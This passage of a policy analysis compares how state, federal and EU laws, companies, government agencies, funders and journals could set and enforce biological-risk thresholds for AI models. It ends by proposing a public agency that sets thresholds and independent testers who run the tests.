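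Under SB 53, companies assessing a model's risk don't have to count information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a general AI model. They can therefore exclude information found in a textbook, but not information available only from other AI models, such as the open-weight GLM-5.2. OpenAI's own policy might let it relax a safeguard because a rival's model gives the same help, but SB 53 would still require it to include that help in its risk assessment.

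A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This gives outsiders the record of changes they need, but it may come too late to affect a release. Anthropic published its new wording for CB-2 before it released Mythos 5, but the 30-day limit would have let it publish afterwards.

Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation. The framework duty applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so one fine is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does protect employees who assess these risks and report a danger. But most incidents that companies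 must report involve harm that has already happened. Anthropic probably would not have had to report that its filters were off for 11 months on contractors' exchanges, because nobody is known to have been hurt.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and also lets companies set their own thresholds. It raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations and creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can write further reporting rules. That office could require more detail about companies' thresholds, but the text doesn't clearly let it set them.

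The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and let it see unredacted documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor judges whether the company has complied with the Act, including its own framework, so a company with a recklessly high threshold could pass if it did everything it had promised. The audit could still catch a company that skipped a test or ignored the result.

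There may not be enough qualified auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, and that safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. For biological thresholds, an auditor would also need someone who can tell a rigorous virology test from a weak one.

### The European Union

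The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements some other way.

Every signatory must consider the risk of biological attacks. It normally has to define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. It also has to explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin. The company still chooses where to set each level. A limit on how often a model answers restricted questions, like xAI's, would probably not be enough by itself, because it doesn't measure capability.

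Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask a company to restrict or withdraw it. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers put the Commission in a much better position than a state attorney general to challenge a threshold it considers too weak.

### Biological tools are mostly outside these laws

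All three state laws cover only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. AlphaFold 3 used roughly 1/725 of that, and it is too specialised to qualify anyway. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York expressly exempts academic research at accredited universities, whereas California doesn't. This difference hardly matters for biological tools, since California's law wouldn't cover an academic protein model even without an exemption.

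| Law | Who sets the biological threshold | Who enforces the law | Does it reach academic biological tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The company, in a form the Code prescribes | European Commission | Generally not, because the tools are too specialised and the Act exempts AI made solely for research |
| California SB 53 | The company | Attorney general | Generally not, because the tools are too small and specialised |
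| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | The company | Attorney general, with a new state office | No, for the same reasons, and it exempts research at New York universities |
| Illinois Act, with audits from 2028 | The company | Attorney general, with a yearly outside audit | Generally not, for the same reasons as in California |

The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Some small biological tools may already pose such risks.

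### Federal tests without a federal rule

President Trump's order on advanced AI, signed on 2 June 2026, lets developers choose whether to submit new models to federal cybersecurity agencies, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* notes that the order does not require a licence or approval. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, covers biosecurity in its pre-release tests, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes its agreements with developers as voluntary too. The accord that Trump and six technology executives signed in September is also voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute likewise relies on companies' cooperation to test their models.

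Congress is considering stronger federal powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would let the federal government block releases, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million to train. That is about 10,000 times the estimated cost of RoseTTAFold, so the bill would exclude nearly all biological tools.

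The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, could weaken the state laws. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new substantive transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations on AI developers. Under a sponsor's summary from November, the bill would instead preserve more protective state laws, but no bill text had followed by the end of that month. Democrats take control of Congress in January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier models, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

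### Companies and industry bodies

There are good reasons to let developers set thresholds. They know their models best and can restrict one within hours, as Anthropic did when it withdrew Fable. They can also act before there is proof, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. But a company that sets its own threshold loses customers if the threshold is low, while the public bears most of the harm if it is too high.

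Anterola and colleagues add that when nobody can compare thresholds, a company can weaken its own and still claim to be as careful as its rivals, which pressures them to do the same. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem when it calls safety "a collective action problem", as does Google DeepMind when it says its framework will protect society only if other relevant organisations provide similar protection.

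An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could reduce this pressure by getting its members to adopt a common floor. It could draw on their expertise and update a test faster than a legislature could. But the companies closest to the floor would gain the most from raising it, and a company outside the body could ignore it. A body that depends on its members' fees would also struggle to punish the largest of them. Anterola and colleagues accept that enforcing a common floor would take an oversight body with the power to audit and impose consequences.

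### Government evaluators

Bloomfield and colleagues want a federal agency to evaluate a narrow class of biological models before release, regardless of who funded them, and to impose safety measures where needed. The class would include very large models trained on biological data, and smaller ones trained on especially sensitive data that few people can obtain. The second group would include small academic models that the state laws miss.

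They don't think voluntary checks are enough, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, model developers often know little about biosecurity, and there is no standard way to assess the risk. They point out that nobody relies on scientists' voluntary promises to protect human subjects or to handle live Ebola virus safely.

A US rule could cover much of the field. In 2024, Bloomfield and colleagues examined 59 publications on biological models and found that 58% had an American author, as did 18 of the 20 models trained with the most computing power. The rule would still miss much of the rest, and some developers might move their work abroad to avoid it.

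A government agency may also be slow or have conflicts of interest, since the same government may buy a company's models and want its country to lead in AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House helped stop a Utah bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans. Governments can also act too fast. According to SecureBio, officials raised their concerns about Fable through back-channel talks before the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. An agency would be harder for either side to pressure if it published its criteria and had to give reasons for its decisions.

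### Required testing with liability protection

SecureBio proposes that the government require an independent test of biological capabilities for any model it buys or deploys. Developers who submitted their models for testing and dealt with the risks found would get some protection from lawsuits.

Without this protection, testing can raise a company's expected legal costs, because a test can create evidence that the company knew about a danger. Suppose an untested model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to $10 billion in damage, and a court would hold the company liable in 20% of such cases. The expected legal cost is $2 million. Testing and repairs halve the chance of damage, but the records they leave raise the chance of liability to 60%. The expected cost rises to $3 million, so the company saves money by not testing. If legal protection reduces the chance of liability to 10%, the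 expected cost falls to $500,000 and testing becomes the cheaper choice.

The same protection could make companies careless about anything the test doesn't cover, and leave victims without compensation. It should therefore apply only to risks that the test examined, and only if an outside tester confirms the repair. It should also end when the company changes the model or its safeguards. A company that hid a result should get no protection.

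Because the test would be enforced through government purchasing, companies that don't sell to the government could skip it, as could foreign developers of open-weight models and most university laboratories. SecureBio is paid to test models, so it would probably gain work from its own proposal. That is a reason for someone else to choose the testers, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

SecureBio wants a national standard that keeps advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default, but it doesn't specify who would declare that a model had crossed a threshold or what should happen next. Virginia is studying a voluntary scheme in which expert bodies would check AI systems against safety benchmarks and give those that pass a seal of approval, though someone would still have to decide what counts as a pass.

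### Funders and journals

Funders have more power over openly released biological tools than any of the state laws do. They can make a safety assessment a condition of a grant and withhold later payments from a laboratory that publishes without one. They can also pay for the servers and staff that managed access requires. Bloomfield and colleagues point to the US National Institutes of Health, a major funder of medical research, whose rules already control the sharing of certain human genomic data.

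A funder decides on a grant before the tool exists, so it can't know exactly what the tool will do. It could ask for a short assessment at the start and a fuller one before release, with a reviewer from outside the project. Funders also have a mild conflict of interest, because they like to see their grants lead to widely used tools. Their rules don't apply to privately funded start-ups.

Journals can't do as much, because they usually see a tool late, if at all. Once the weights are online, an editor who asks for a risk assessment can only discourage future releases. But in the few cases where openness is dangerous, journals could stop pushing authors towards it and accept private access for reviewers in place of published weights, as long as an independent biosecurity reviewer agreed that the restriction was justified.

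### Dividing the decision

| Decision-maker | Expertise and speed | Conflict of interest | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model best and can act within hours | Severe, since restrictions can cost it sales | Weak, unless a regulator can challenge the threshold itself |
| Industry body | High expertise, but members have to agree | Considerable, since members pay for it | Weak outside its membership |
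| Government agency | Has intelligence on attackers, but may lack staff and be slow | Moderate, since it may also buy or promote AI | Strongest, if it must publish reasons and hear appeals |
| Funders and journals | Know the science, but may lack biosecurity expertise | Mild to moderate | Limited to the people they fund or publish |

A public agency should set the threshold, because the decision depends partly on how much risk the public should bear and how much medical research it is willing to delay. Developers and outside scientists should propose the tests, and independent testers should run them. The agency should set the passing result before testing begins and decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

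A company should be free to restrict a model immediately, without the agency's agreement, because speed matters most when someone discovers a danger. It should need that agreement only to publish the weights of a model in the covered class or to remove a restriction that the agency requires. The agency could have 60 days to object to removing a restriction on a hosted model. If it doesn't object, the company could go ahead, because it can restore the restriction later. Publishing weights should require an explicit decision from the agency, with a published deadline and a right of appeal so that an understaffed agency can't block a useful tool by doing nothing.

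No US agency today has the power to set and enforce a threshold for restricting access to biological models. Until one does, funders are best placed to require tests of academic tools, and they could do so in their next round of grants.
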